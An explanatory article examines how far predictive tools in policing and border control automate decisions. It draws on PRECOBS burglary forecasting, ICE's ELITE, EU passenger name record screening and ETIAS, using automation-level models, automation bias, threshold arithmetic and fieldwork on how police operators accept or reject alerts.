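# Predictive tools in policing, border control and intelligence: when is a decision automated?

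## Predictive tools, automated decisions and the sociotechnical approach

A predictive tool is software that estimates a future or hidden fact, such as a burglary in the coming days or a person's current address, so that an agency can act on the estimate. Police forces, border authorities and intelligence services use many such tools, and people disagree about who makes the resulting decisions. A decision is automated if its outcome for a person follows from a computer's output without a human judgement that could have changed it, though legal definitions vary. In decision support, an official receives the software's output and remains formally responsible for deciding. Agencies usually describe their tools as decision support, but critics often reply that the official merely follows the output.

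IBM promoted predictive policing in a 2012 commercial in which a police officer, informed by the equipment in the patrol car, reaches a convenience store before a robber does and waits in the parking lot. The robber turns round and leaves. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021) contrasts this advert with findings from three years of field research with German and Swiss police. One officer described a forecasting system that the department could have fully automated but chose not to: "The human makes the final decision." The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gives a similar assurance about ELITE, a mapping tool for immigration enforcement, saying that it does not regard the tool's outputs as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Tech Policy Press) describes the same software as helping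 agents decide which neighbourhoods to raid.

The tools in dispute differ a good deal:

- Police departments in Bavaria, Zurich and Aargau, among others, have worked with place-based forecasts from PRECOBS, a German program that estimates where burglars will strike again soon after a recorded burglary.
- Police in the United States in particular have taken an interest in person-based prediction, which attaches a score or flag to an individual.
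- US immigration officers screen visa applications with a search tool that draws on facial recognition to detect fraud, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology.
- US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, built by the company Palantir, to fill a map with potential deportation targets and open a dossier on each. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* adds that agents also see a "confidence score" for the person's address.
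- The US National Security Agency and its British counterpart GCHQ sift bulk communications data by pattern recognition and similar techniques, a practice that Amoore and Raley (2017), in *Securing with algorithms*, discuss in the light of Edward Snowden's disclosures.

Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 83 AI uses at US Customs and Border Protection and 51 at ICE in the department's 2025 inventory. ICE's figure had nearly doubled in a year. These counts cover all kinds of AI. The DHS inventory also includes a program that checks whether an uploaded photo is suitable for a work permit card.

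### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were describing degrees of automation long before police departments bought forecasting software. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a ten-level scale for the remote control of underwater vehicles, where an operator supervises a machine that can do some things by itself. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10, the computer does the whole job without any input from the person.

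A single number for the level of automation poorly describes a tool that does several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree within a single system.

In burglary forecasting with PRECOBS, the degree of automation differs across four stages. Officers describe the break-in and enter the details in a database, and a colleague in the back office imports the weekend's cases into the program, so people do most of the gathering. The analysis is almost fully automatic. After a few mouse clicks, the software marks the areas where it estimates a raised risk. Each marked area is an alert that the officer at the computer confirms or drops, which is close to level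 5. Patrols then drive through the area, and the software contributes only the map. ELITE has a similar split at the start of its process. According to the US Department of Homeland Security's inventory entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the AI extracts addresses from rap sheets and warrants, a task that used to take officers a lot of time, and the officers get leads to work with.

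More automation is not always better, even on engineering grounds. Researchers on human-computer interaction long assumed that it was, because a machine that took over a task would free people for more useful work. Egbert and Leese review later research in which high levels of automation tended to make operators less aware of what was going on and to erode their skills, which is a problem when the system fails and somebody has to take over. Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore want designers to judge a level of automation first by its effect on human performance, and only then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, crime analysts who used to look for patterns themselves now check the ones that software has found.

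The scale is a limited guide to behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex systems, agree with Kaber that models of this kind may fail to describe what operators do, and that outcomes depend on more than how people process information. The levels are useful for describing what a system permits, but finding out what happens in a police station requires observing the work there.

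### In the loop, on the loop, and automation bias

Levels 5 and 6 are one step apart on the scale, but the person's role differs in kind. At level 5 the person is *in the loop*. The process halts until they approve, so nothing happens while they are away. At level 6 the person is *on the loop*. The process runs by default while they watch and may veto it, so everything goes through if they are away. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approval at level 5 to a gate and the veto at level 6 to a switch.

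The same person can be in the loop for one process and on the loop for another. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. In a police department, an analyst who must release each alert is in the loop for alerts. A supervisor who reviews last month's alerts and adjusts the settings is on the loop, and can affect only future alerts.

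Under Baum and Laux's definition, an official who must sign off on each case is in the loop even if they approve every one without reading it. Baum and Laux conclude that someone on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene may protect people better than someone in the loop who only rubber-stamps decisions. Leese's *Predictive Policing* (2020), a policy paper based on the Swiss and German fieldwork, recommends that software should not proceed at critical points without a user's approval. It also recommends that departments give analysts an explicit right to overturn the software's recommendations and encourage them to question its results.

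The reason for that encouragement is automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, define as the human tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. People sometimes follow the system even against their own reading of a situation. Researchers documented this in aviation well before the current wave of AI. Its causes lie in the design of the software, the person, the organisation and the setting, so it is hard to remove by fixing only one of them.

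Automation bias is hard to prove. If reviewers accept 95 alerts out of 100, they may be deferring to the software, the 95 alerts may be correct, or the reviewers may lack the information to tell. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing the correct answers, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can establish the correct answer for many of the decisions that human overseers make. Experimenters can set tasks with known answers, but a police department usually cannot tell whether an alert was correct. If a predicted burglary does not happen, a patrol may have prevented it, or nobody may have been planning one.

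### The sociotechnical claim

Levels, loops and biases all describe one person using one machine. Leese (2021), in *Security as Socio‐Technical Practice*, argues that this frame is too narrow for police work. He draws on science and technology studies, a field that examines how technical and social arrangements shape each other, to study the discrepancy between what predictive policing software can technically do and how police use it in their daily work. He argues that technology has its effects through its relations with people, rules and routines, and that an analyst who studies the software alone will misjudge those effects. A sociotechnical system is the software together with the people, workloads and habits that determine what effect its output has.

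Technical capacity is therefore weak evidence of how automated a practice is. The officer who said that the human makes the final decision also said that the technology was ready for full automation. Someone who had read only the product specification could have wrongly placed that department near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A specification can also make a practice look less automated than it is. Software with an approval button looks like decision support, but it becomes something close to full automation in an office where staff only have time to press the button.

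Egbert and Leese work the claim out as a chain with four steps:

1. Crime data. A crime occurs, someone reports it, and officers turn what they find into database entries.
2. Analysis. The software computes risk estimates, and a person and the program divide the work of producing and checking them.
3. Visualisation and dissemination. Maps and short memos go from the back office to central planning and on to local stations.
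4. Patrol. Officers drive to the marked areas, watch, and perhaps stop people.

The patrols may alter what happens in the area and what the police record there, and those records feed the next round.

Egbert and Leese call the work of getting from one step to the next "translation", because each handover connects people with different jobs and different ideas of what matters. They count morning briefings, election campaigns and gut feelings as parts of the system, along with the algorithm. A forecast can fail at any handover. If a shift supervisor has no car to spare, an alert has no effect on the street, however quickly the software computed it. The sociotechnical view differs from the simpler idea that humans check the machine's work, because some of the people who determine a forecast's effect never see the software.

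The evidence for the chain is substantial but limited to Germany and Switzerland. Egbert and Leese studied seven German and four Swiss police departments between 2016 and 2019, conducting 62 interviews, watching analysts at work and collecting 378 documents. In every department, the software had a human operator in the loop who could and did reject alerts. *Predictive policing and negotiations of (in)formality*, a separate study based on Swiss policy documents and exploratory interviews with officers and developers, also found that people were central to turning the software's output into decisions.

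Police interviewees have a reason to stress human control because they answer for the results, so observations of analysts at their screens are stronger evidence than the interviewees' assurances. Researchers can be influenced too. Evans, Leese and Rychnovská (2020), in *Science, technology, security*, warn that scholars who work closely with security agencies can adopt the agencies' framing. Egbert and Leese studied forecasts about places, and they say their findings may not generalise easily because police organisation varies so much between countries and regions.

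### The case for studying the software

According to the opposing view, a tool's design and default settings constrain users so tightly that the software is the right thing to study, and the office around it matters little. Amoore and Raley's essay already contains much of the argument for this. An analyst can judge only what appears on the screen, and the algorithm selects what appears there. The analyst cannot inspect how it made that selection, least of all with machine learning, where the system derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Egbert and Leese concede part of this. They write that the more complex the calculation, the harder it becomes for users to challenge the result, and the more authority the machine acquires.

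Baum and Laux distinguish a person who could have reached the same judgement without the system from one whose judgement depends on how the system represents the world. As a less clear-cut case of the second, they mention an analyst whose intuitions have been shaped by long exposure to a predictive model. Such an analyst may reject alerts quite often and still provide little independent check, because their sense of what a suspicious pattern looks like came from the software. If that is right, counting rejections or observing the analyst at work will lead us to overestimate human control. Examining the program's data and settings also has a practical advantage, since a vendor may sell one program to many agencies and a single examination would tell us something about all of them.

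Amoore and Raley stop short of this conclusion. They distrust the "human in the loop" as a safeguard, but they regard a security decision as the joint product of people and machines. They observe that an algorithm already contains many human choices, including which data to train it on and where to set its threshold, the score above which it singles out a case. Agencies make some of those choices. Leese (2024), in *Staying in control of technology*, examines police departments that replaced commercial forecasting software with their own. In such a department, the organisation itself designs the software, but the officer on duty still cannot change the settings.

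Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples. PRECOBS uses a few facts about each burglary, such as the time, method, loot and address, all of which an officer can look up. Amoore and Raley are writing about systems that find patterns in more data than anyone could read. It would be a mistake to extend the reassuring result for tools like PRECOBS to intelligence triage, or to assume that a burglary forecast is inscrutable because some algorithms are.

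The two views sometimes lead to different predictions. If the organisation matters most, the same program should lead to different police action in different departments. If the design matters most, departments with the same program should end up acting alike, and a new program should change what they do even when the staff and the rules stay the same. Six of the eleven departments that Egbert and Leese studied used PRECOBS at some point, which allows a rough comparison, though the researchers caution that they did not set out to make a formal one. Such a comparison would also have to cover the streets for which the software raised no alert, because even an analyst with full authority to reject any alert has no occasion to judge them.

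## What the software settles before anyone looks

The people who choose what data the software uses and what score triggers an alert settle in advance the cases that never reach an analyst. Lawmakers, vendors, police managers and analysts each make some of these choices, and in passenger screening airlines have also had a part.

### Records, targets and scores

The first choice is which records the software uses. For *Infrastructure shortcuts*, Marciniak interviewed 18 analysts and planners from British and American police forces, and 12 employees of five companies that sell place-based forecasts. A data scientist at one company preferred incidents called in by the public to those that officers find themselves, such as traffic stops. Using incidents that officers find could create a feedback loop, in which records from past patrols send officers back to the same places. Marciniak finds the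 best evidence for such a loop in a 2016 study by Lum and Isaac, who applied a copy of the US vendor PredPol's algorithm to drug crimes, which police usually discover themselves. The forecasts further concentrated police activity in areas where it was already high.

Using calls from the public largely removes that loop, but the calls include duplicates, mistakes and hoaxes, especially about gunshots, and some people are more likely to call the police than others. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) discusses a crime prediction algorithm for Chicago that no police department had deployed. The algorithm's developers concede that the city's crime logs are probably biased by both uneven reporting and uneven surveillance, and that statistical corrections cannot reliably remove these biases. A patrol officer looking at a box on a map cannot tell which records went into it.

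The next choice is what to predict. The products that Marciniak studied forecast crime that police record, that clusters in place and time, and that a patrol might deter. They hardly cover offences that victims rarely report. Some companies let a police force rank crime types by importance and enter how likely a patrol is to affect each one, so a police manager makes part of this choice. If nobody sets the ranking, the most frequent and most predictable offences get priority by default. Ranking crimes well is hard. One British officer in a planning role liked the idea of weighting each crime by the length of the sentence it carries, then realised during the interview that this left out urgency, public confidence and how residents perceive crime.

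The company's developers usually decide how to compute the score, including which variables to use and how to weight them. They also have to fit the model to each customer, because some departments record a single time for an incident, while others record the period in which it probably happened. Some developers add data on lighting, weather or footfall to reduce their dependence on police data. Commercial products are often proprietary, so the public, and sometimes the police, cannot examine these decisions.

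### Thresholds, lists and displays

An agency needs a rule for turning scores into action. It can set a threshold and raise an alert for every case above it, or it can fix the length of a list and fill it with the highest-scoring cases. Under a threshold, the outcome for each case depends on its own score, and the number of alerts varies. With a fixed list, the workload stays the same, but a case can drop off because other cases got worse, so a street could lose its patrol even though its own risk had not changed.

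Some police analysts can move the threshold themselves, but patrol officers who use commercial forecasts see what the vendor and their managers have chosen. A product manager told Marciniak that the company shows officers a few boxes instead of one, and suggests several tactics, so that they feel they have some say. The manager also described balancing boxes that officers already agree with against boxes that surprise them a little, because officers lose interest in a map that only confirms what they know. One company randomises which predicted areas officers see, partly to prevent over-policing and partly to keep the work interesting. Some products also let senior officers add areas by hand.

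An officer who picks one of three boxes chooses only among those three. The interviews are good evidence of what the designers intended, but weaker evidence of how much the display changes where officers go, because the vendors have a commercial interest in believing that it does.

### A traveller-screening example

Suppose a border agency screens 1,000,000 travellers, of whom 100 are targets, such as drug couriers. At a given threshold, the software flags 80% of the targets and mistakenly flags 0.5% of everyone else.

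That gives 80 true hits. The other 999,900 travellers produce about 5,000 false ones, so only about 1.6% of the hits are right (80 out of 5,080). This happens without any malfunction in the software, because there are nearly 10,000 ordinary travellers for every target, and even a small error rate produces far more false hits than true ones. For half of the hits to be right at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.008%.

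At three minutes a hit, review takes about 254 hours, or more than six weeks for one officer working 40 hours a week. A good reviewer would reject nearly all of these hits, but a careless one who rejected them all would still be right more than 98% of the time while catching nobody. We can therefore learn little about the quality of a review from a high override rate unless we also know how rare the targets are.

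Moving the threshold changes all of these figures together. The size of the changes can be calculated by assuming that the scores of targets and of other travellers each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the targets' curve higher up the scale. The two rates above then put the centres of the curves about 3.4 standard deviations apart, and the results for any other threshold can be calculated from that distance.

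| Threshold | Targets flagged | Targets missed | False hits | Hits that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 55 | 45 | 500 | 9.9% | 28 hours |
| As in the example | 80 | 20 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 254 hours |
| Lower | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 0.2% | 2,505 hours |

Moving from the middle row to the lower threshold catches 16 more couriers and adds about 45,000 false hits, or roughly 2,800 for each extra courier. Moving to the higher threshold instead lets 25 more couriers through and avoids about 4,500 false hits, or 180 for each courier missed. The agency cannot choose a row from statistics alone, because the choice depends on how bad it is to miss a courier compared with stopping an innocent person, and whoever sets the threshold makes that judgment for all million travellers at once.

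The staffing budget often determines how many hits the software lists. If the unit has 40 hours for the job, it can review 800 hits, so the software has to list only the 800 highest scores. Under the same assumptions, those include about 59 of the 100 targets. The unit can miss the other 41 couriers without anyone there having decided that this was acceptable.

### The travellers nobody reviews

In the original example, the software clears about 994,900 people, including 20 couriers, without any official looking at them. An agency could truthfully say that a human reviews every hit, but for more than 99% of travellers the screening result comes from the computer alone. By the definition used here, each of this tool's clearances is an automated decision, though a border guard may still stop a cleared traveller for some other reason.

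Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine this kind of process, in which several stages, some automated and some manual, lead to one outcome. They are writing about Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. They raise five complications, all of which come up in the traveller example:

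- Human input can be adequate in general and still be absent for a subset of people. In the example, the "subset" is almost everybody.
- It is unclear where the decision is. It could be the moment a score crosses the threshold, the reviewer's confirmation, or the border guard's choice to search a bag.
- A process may have the potential to affect people seriously but do so only for some of them. A cleared traveller went through the same scoring as one whom officers later searched, and it is uncertain whether the law should count what could have happened or only what did.
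- An early automated step can rule out an outcome whatever a human does later. The best reviewer in the world cannot find the 20 missed couriers in a list that omits them.
- Attention to the final step can distract from the earlier ones, including the choice of threshold.

Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators will struggle to derive clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic cases. In a 2022 review for the online journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt calls the fifth complication perhaps the most significant, because earlier automated steps shape the options of the person who makes the final decision.

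It is mostly right that clearing a traveller is hardly a decision about them, since they lose nothing and would not want a review. The argument is less convincing when an alert brings something people want. Residents of an unmarked area may get fewer burglary patrols, and they have no rejected alert to complain about. Missed cases also matter to the agency and to anyone the couriers go on to harm.

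An agency could check a random sample of the people it clears, but this takes more work than it seems. With 20 couriers among 994,900 travellers, officials would have to examine almost 50,000 people on average to find one. That would take about 2,500 hours at three minutes each, assuming three minutes with a file is enough to recognise a courier. Agencies therefore learn very little about their misses, although they learn a good deal about their false alarms through routine work.

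### Passenger name records in the EU

The EU runs a real system of this kind using passenger name records (PNR), the booking data that airlines hold, such as the itinerary, payment method, luggage and contact details. Airlines send these records to a passenger information unit in each member state. According to the European Commission's (2020) review of the PNR Directive, the data arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, and software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects and with a set of rules that the directive calls pre-determined criteria.

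The rules describe travel that resembles what offenders do. National authorities gave the Commission several examples:

- a booking through a travel agency that traffickers are known to use;
- a route that is both longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose;
- luggage that does not suit the destination and length of stay;
- a ticket for one person bought with a suspected trafficker's credit card.

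Staff in the units develop and update these rules from past data. In one case, they wrote criteria after arresting several drug smugglers, and the criteria later led them to an unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin. This method is limited because staff can't base rules on smugglers who were never caught.

*Expanding travel surveillance*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, likewise separates checking passport-type data against watchlists from profiling with the wider range of booking data. When a watchlist check flags a passenger who has the same name as a wanted person, the reviewer can often tell whether they are the same person by comparing other details. When profiling flags a booking that matches a smuggling rule, the reviewer can confirm the match, but only a search at the airport can show whether the passenger is smuggling anything.

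The directive forbids every unit to use data that reveal ethnicity, religion, health and similar characteristics, and national authorities told the Commission that their systems filter such data out automatically. But four member states had failed to write the ban on discriminatory criteria correctly into national law. The directive also required airlines to pass on only data they already collected for their own business, so their commercial practices partly determined what the police could screen. EU Regulation 2025/13 changes this by ensuring that the units also receive passport-type data. The German system still does not cover passengers on private flights, and the German government does not know how many people enter the country that way.

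Each hit must then go to a person. The Commission reports that every member state has written this duty into law, and that technical design and internal procedures enforce it. This shows that somebody looks at each hit, but not how carefully. The figures for hits passed on are limited evidence on that question. In 2019, automated processing singled out 0.59% of passengers, and the units passed 0.11% on to police or other authorities. In 2018, the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%.

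More recent figures come from Germany. The government's answer to a parliamentary question, published as the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), reports 176.9 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. Database comparisons produced 242,427 cases and rules produced 4,615. Staff reviewed all of them and forwarded 100,406. An earlier answer, the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), gives the corresponding figures for 2024.

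| | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Share of hits passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 41% |

The German percentages are cases divided by passengers, so they are only roughly comparable with the EU ones. Still, reviewers dropped more than half of the hits in every row, so they were not simply approving whatever the software produced. Many of the rejected hits may have been easy ones, such as two people with the same name, and we cannot tell from the totals how reviewers handle difficult cases.

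The workload does not prove that reviewers are rushed. At three minutes a case, Germany's 247,042 cases would take about 12,350 hours. The passenger information unit, which belongs to the Federal Criminal Police Office, has 100 posts. If half of those posts were devoted to reviewing hits, at 1,600 hours a year each, reviewers could spend about 19 minutes on each case.

Less than 2% of the German cases came from rules. The great majority were matches with existing police alerts, so the system mainly finds people and objects that the police are already looking for. The rules flagged about 26 passengers per million, compared with roughly 5,080 in the worked example, so they act like a very high threshold. In October 2025, 83 rules were active: 53 for the federal police, 27 for customs and three for the Federal Criminal Police Office. One had run since December 2021, but 66 were less than a year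 old. These agencies have a large say in what the software looks for, unlike the police officers who receive a vendor's boxes.

The share of correct hits is harder to establish. In 2025, German police and customs officers met and identified a wanted person in 12,819 cases (about 5% of all hits), of which 1,556 led to arrest (0.6% of all hits). The true share of correct matches is probably higher, because some passengers book a flight and do not take it. The government has not evaluated the outcomes of the 76,204 referrals that concerned objects. The published total of referrals does not separate rule matches from database matches, so nobody can use it to calculate how accurate the rules are.

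heise online's report on the 2024 figures (2025) divides arrests by the total number of passenger records and calls the success rate very low. That measure is misleading, because airlines may send several records for one passenger and most passengers are not wanted for anything. Even a perfect system would score badly on it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, makes a better criticism. The Commission had supported its case for PNR with a handful of successful investigations, and the board replied that one has to weigh these against the mass of data processed.

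None of these figures include the offenders who passed through unflagged. The European Union's PNR Directive requires governments to report at least how many passengers' data they collected and how many passengers they identified for further examination, but it does not require them to estimate how many offenders they missed.

The Commission writes that most passengers produce no match, so their data are "not further accessed", and it regards this as a benefit. This is a fair point about privacy, since few people would want an official to read their booking. The statement also confirms that software alone settles the pre-flight check for nearly every passenger. Officials can search the stored records later, but usually only after the passenger has landed. German authorities and their foreign partners made 7,120 requests for such searches in 2025.

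How much the automated clearance matters depends on the checks that follow it. A passenger arriving from outside the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine border checks between them, still meets a border guard, but a passenger on a flight within the area usually faces no passport check on arrival. By the end of 2025 Germany was screening all incoming flight routes from other EU countries, although in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice had limited such screening to selected routes.

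### ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen travellers who do not need a visa. Under the 2018 regulation that created it, software will compare each application with databases, a watchlist and screening rules that combine indicators such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. The system will automatically authorise applications without a hit, and officials will examine the others. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* (2026) tells applicants to expect an answer within minutes in most cases, and a longer wait if somebody has to check the file.

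ETIAS has not started, and in August 2026 the EU postponed it indefinitely (Euronews, *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely*, 2026). *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributes the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, the database that replaces passport stamps. According to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* (2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since told member states to expect a launch in 2027, but the Commission will set a date only once the necessary conditions are in place. On 1 December, The Brussels Times' *EU plans new digital travel app to cut border queues, boost security* (2026) still described ETIAS as a planned system.

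The ETIAS screening rules have produced no results yet. An authorisation will not guarantee entry, because border police will still check each traveller's passport and the other conditions for a short stay. The software can grant an authorisation by itself, but only an official can refuse one.

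## How police analysts accept and reject burglary forecasts

The ETIAS software will be able to grant a travel authorisation without an official, but an alert from PRECOBS, the German burglary forecasting program, cannot lead to a patrol until an analyst accepts it. Police departments call this analyst the operator. Egbert and Leese, who watched operators do their daily checks, describe which alerts operators accept, which they reject and why rejecting one can be difficult.

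### From a burglary to an alert

PRECOBS relies on the near-repeat pattern, in which the risk of another burglary rises in the surrounding streets for several days after the first. Criminologists attribute this to professional burglars, who choose a promising neighbourhood, get to know it, and burgle it a few times in quick succession before moving on. This explanation does not cover break-ins committed on impulse or because of a private quarrel, since those offenders have no particular reason to return to the same street.

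The software therefore has to pick out burglaries that look professional and happened where series are common. Before a department starts using PRECOBS, a simulation replays its past burglaries to find the areas where further break-ins most often followed the first. Departments usually have separate sets of these near-repeat areas for different seasons, because burglars like to work after dark but before residents get home, and they have more time to do so in winter.

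Near-repeat areas can contain a small share of burglaries. *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner and Dohse, 2023) evaluates a trial of PRECOBS by the Stuttgart and Karlsruhe police in Baden-Württemberg, Germany. Of 822 burglaries there in the winter of 2017–18, 75 (9%) fell inside a near-repeat area. The rest could not trigger an automatic alert, even if a professional burglar committed them.

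When a new burglary falls inside an area, the software compares the record with a list of triggers and anti-triggers. A quietly drilled window and missing jewellery are triggers, because they suggest a burglar who avoids noise and takes things that are easy to carry and sell. A smashed window or a stolen television is an anti-trigger. If the record points to a professional, the software raises an alert, which in Baden-Württemberg usually covered everything within 500 metres for seven days. A developer told Egbert and Leese that any capable police officer could do the same analysis, but a machine does not get tired.

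### The morning check

Operators usually start the program between 10 and 11 in the morning. By then, residents have noticed and reported most of the night's burglaries, and colleagues have checked the records. The results are ready 15 to 30 minutes later, in time for the next patrol shift. One department added an evening run but soon found it of little use, because the department expected hardly any burglaries during the night. An officer compared the alerts to a weather forecast, which people want once in the morning and not all day.

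The speed of the calculation makes little difference to the overall process. In the Baden-Württemberg trial, the median time from the burglary until the operator forwarded the alert was 21 hours, so spending another ten minutes on a doubtful case would have added little to the delay.

The screen marks missing values in yellow, triggers in blue and anti-triggers in magenta, so the operator can quickly see what supports an alert and where the record has gaps. The colours show only what is in the database, and operators often reject an alert because of information from elsewhere.

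On a Monday in the summer of 2016, an officer in a Swiss police station ran the weekend's burglaries through PRECOBS and checked the data behind each alert. One break-in seemed to result from relationship trouble, which made a second one nearby unlikely, so the officer rejected that alert. The officer accepted the others and wrote a memo recommending measures for each.

Operators gave similar examples in interviews. One described a break-in at a flat that had stood empty for four weeks, where somebody may have needed a place to sleep. Another remembered burglaries in which only a television was missing, and it turned out that a former partner who owned it had taken it back after a break-up. If only a PlayStation is missing, operators suspect a quarrel or drugs. They also reject alerts about bicycles stolen from a basement, because the professional burglars they are after are not interested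 in basements, even though a basement formally counts as part of the flat. In each case, the operator works out who probably broke in and why, and then considers whether that person would break in again nearby.

Some of this does not need a human. A developer could write a rule that ignores basements, and a stolen television is already an anti-trigger if the officer at the scene records it properly. The empty flat is harder to automate, because somebody has to know that it was empty.

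Operators also disagree with one another. One would reject an alert if a witness had seen the burglar, reasoning that the burglar would now avoid the neighbourhood. Another agreed that a sighting lowers the risk, but would keep the alert if the police knew of a series of burglaries in the area. Whether a burglary leads to extra patrols could therefore depend on which operator reviews the alert.

### Why departments kept the human check

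The departments could have let PRECOBS send out its alerts unchecked, but they gave several reasons for not doing so. One interviewee said, "I would never trust a machine 100%." Egbert and Leese found that much of this distrust concerned the departments' own records. Burglary reports contain errors and gaps that investigators correct over the following days, but the software processes the reports as they stand and cannot detect implausible entries.

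Departments also have to justify the patrols and checks that follow an alert, which is easier if somebody understood the reasons for the alert. Public unease added to the pressure to justify them. After the Bavarian police presented PRECOBS in 2014, media reports raised the prospect of officers stopping citizens on the instructions of software. Bavaria's data protection commissioner had no objection to the software under data protection law (Bayerischer Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz, 2015, *Verwendung der Prognosesoftware „Precobs“ durch die Bayerische Polizei*).

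Interviewees agreed less about who should do the checking. Most wanted someone with experience of crime analysis and a good command of spreadsheets and statistics software. Departments usually chose existing staff for PRECOBS and sent them on the manufacturer's two-day course, though some also hired analysts straight from university. Most departments kept a pool of three to six people who could run the program. The choice affects the result, because recognising a squatter or a jealous ex-partner in a burglary report takes knowledge of police work that a statistics course does not provide.

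### How many alerts operators accept

Some departments told Egbert and Leese that their operators accepted about 50% of alerts, and others reported up to 80%. Even at 80%, operators rejected one alert in five, so they were doing more than confirming the software's output.

The recorded figures from Baden-Württemberg look higher. Between August 2017 and June 2018, operators accepted 272 of 308 alerts (88%), with rates of 93% in Stuttgart and 74% in Karlsruhe. But these totals combine three kinds of alert. Automatic alerts follow a burglary inside a near-repeat area. If a burglary happens just outside one, the operator can issue an "operator forecast". Free alerts cover special cases and depend even more on the operator's judgement.

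Only 23% of the accepted alerts were automatic, while 67% were operator forecasts and 10% were free alerts. Operators accepted 64 automatic alerts and rejected 35 alerts of all kinds, so the acceptance rate for automatic alerts was between 65% (if all 35 rejected alerts were automatic) and 100% (if none were).

These operators issued about 200 alerts on their own judgement and rejected 35 of the software's alerts. With the same program, Stuttgart had 213 accepted alerts and Karlsruhe had 60, although Karlsruhe had more burglaries that winter. Geography explains part of the gap, because more of Stuttgart's burglaries happened in or near the areas that the software covers. Gerstner and Dohse conclude that geography does not explain why Stuttgart relied so much more on operator forecasts, which supports the sociotechnical view.

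### Reasons to accept a doubtful alert

Senior officers told operators that they were free to reject alerts, and some encouraged it. But several operators hinted to Egbert and Leese that it was safer to accept a doubtful alert than to reject it and have to justify that decision if a burglary followed.

This caution is reasonable because wrongly rejecting an alert is much easier to notice than wrongly accepting one. If an operator rejects an alert and a burglary happens in that street two days later, anybody can look up who made the decision. If the operator accepts a mistaken alert, police patrol the area, no burglary follows, and the department can count that as prevention. In the Baden-Württemberg trial, though, fewer than half of the alerts were followed by another burglary nearby, whether or not operators forwarded them to the local police.

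The official documentation also favours acceptance. It tells operators to reject an alert only if they know something that clearly contradicts it, such as an arrest not yet entered in the database. On a strict reading, the operator who suspected a squatter would have had to accept the alert, because a suspicion is not a clear contradiction.

Operators often find it hard to explain their doubts. Departments expected reasons for a rejection, but several operators could cite only experience or a "gut feeling". Such feelings can also lead operators to expect burglaries when there has been no alert. One operator described a wealthy neighbourhood of old houses that had been quiet all summer. After two or three burglaries in a row there, the operator would expect more within two to five days, whether or not they formally counted as near repeats.

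Egbert and Leese think these judgements may sometimes be more accurate than the software, given the state of the data. But a hunch is hard to defend against a calculation, and junior operators were less willing than senior ones to insist on theirs. Egbert and Krasmann (2019) likewise describe the acceptance of forecasting software inside police forces as largely a matter of competition between officers' experience and the software's abilities.

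### Second opinions and checklists

Some departments tried to make it easier to disagree with the software. In one, operators had to discuss every alert with a colleague and explain why they accepted or rejected it. This reduces the imbalance between accepting and rejecting, because operators also have to defend accepting a doubtful alert. Another department discussed its alerts in a team meeting every morning.

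A third measure was a written checklist. The operator checks whether the burglar entered the living area or only a basement or garage, how recent the burglary is, and whether the police can narrow down the time of day. The operator also checks whether it could have been an inside job, whether anyone saw the offender, and whether the police have already made an arrest. The answers give the operator a reason to write down, so they no longer have to rely on a feeling.

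A checklist helps only with doubts that its author foresaw, and two colleagues with the same training may overlook the same thing. Egbert and Leese describe both practices in use, but they did not measure whether these led operators to reject more alerts or to make better choices about which to reject.

### Changing the criteria when there are too many alerts

An alert stays active for five to seven days, so each morning's alerts add to those from earlier in the week. One analyst once had twenty active alerts and not enough patrols to cover them. Patrols in busy districts were already going straight from traffic accidents to burglaries and robberies. The analyst had no criteria for ranking the alerts, so he or she picked some at random and postponed the rest. Chance then largely determined which neighbourhoods got extra patrols, even though a person had formally made every decision.

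Other operators changed the software's settings. One described tightening the criteria when there were too many alerts, to get fewer but better ones, and loosening them when there was little to do. Only experienced analysts dared to do this, knowing that they might have to answer for a burglary in an area where their settings had prevented an alert.

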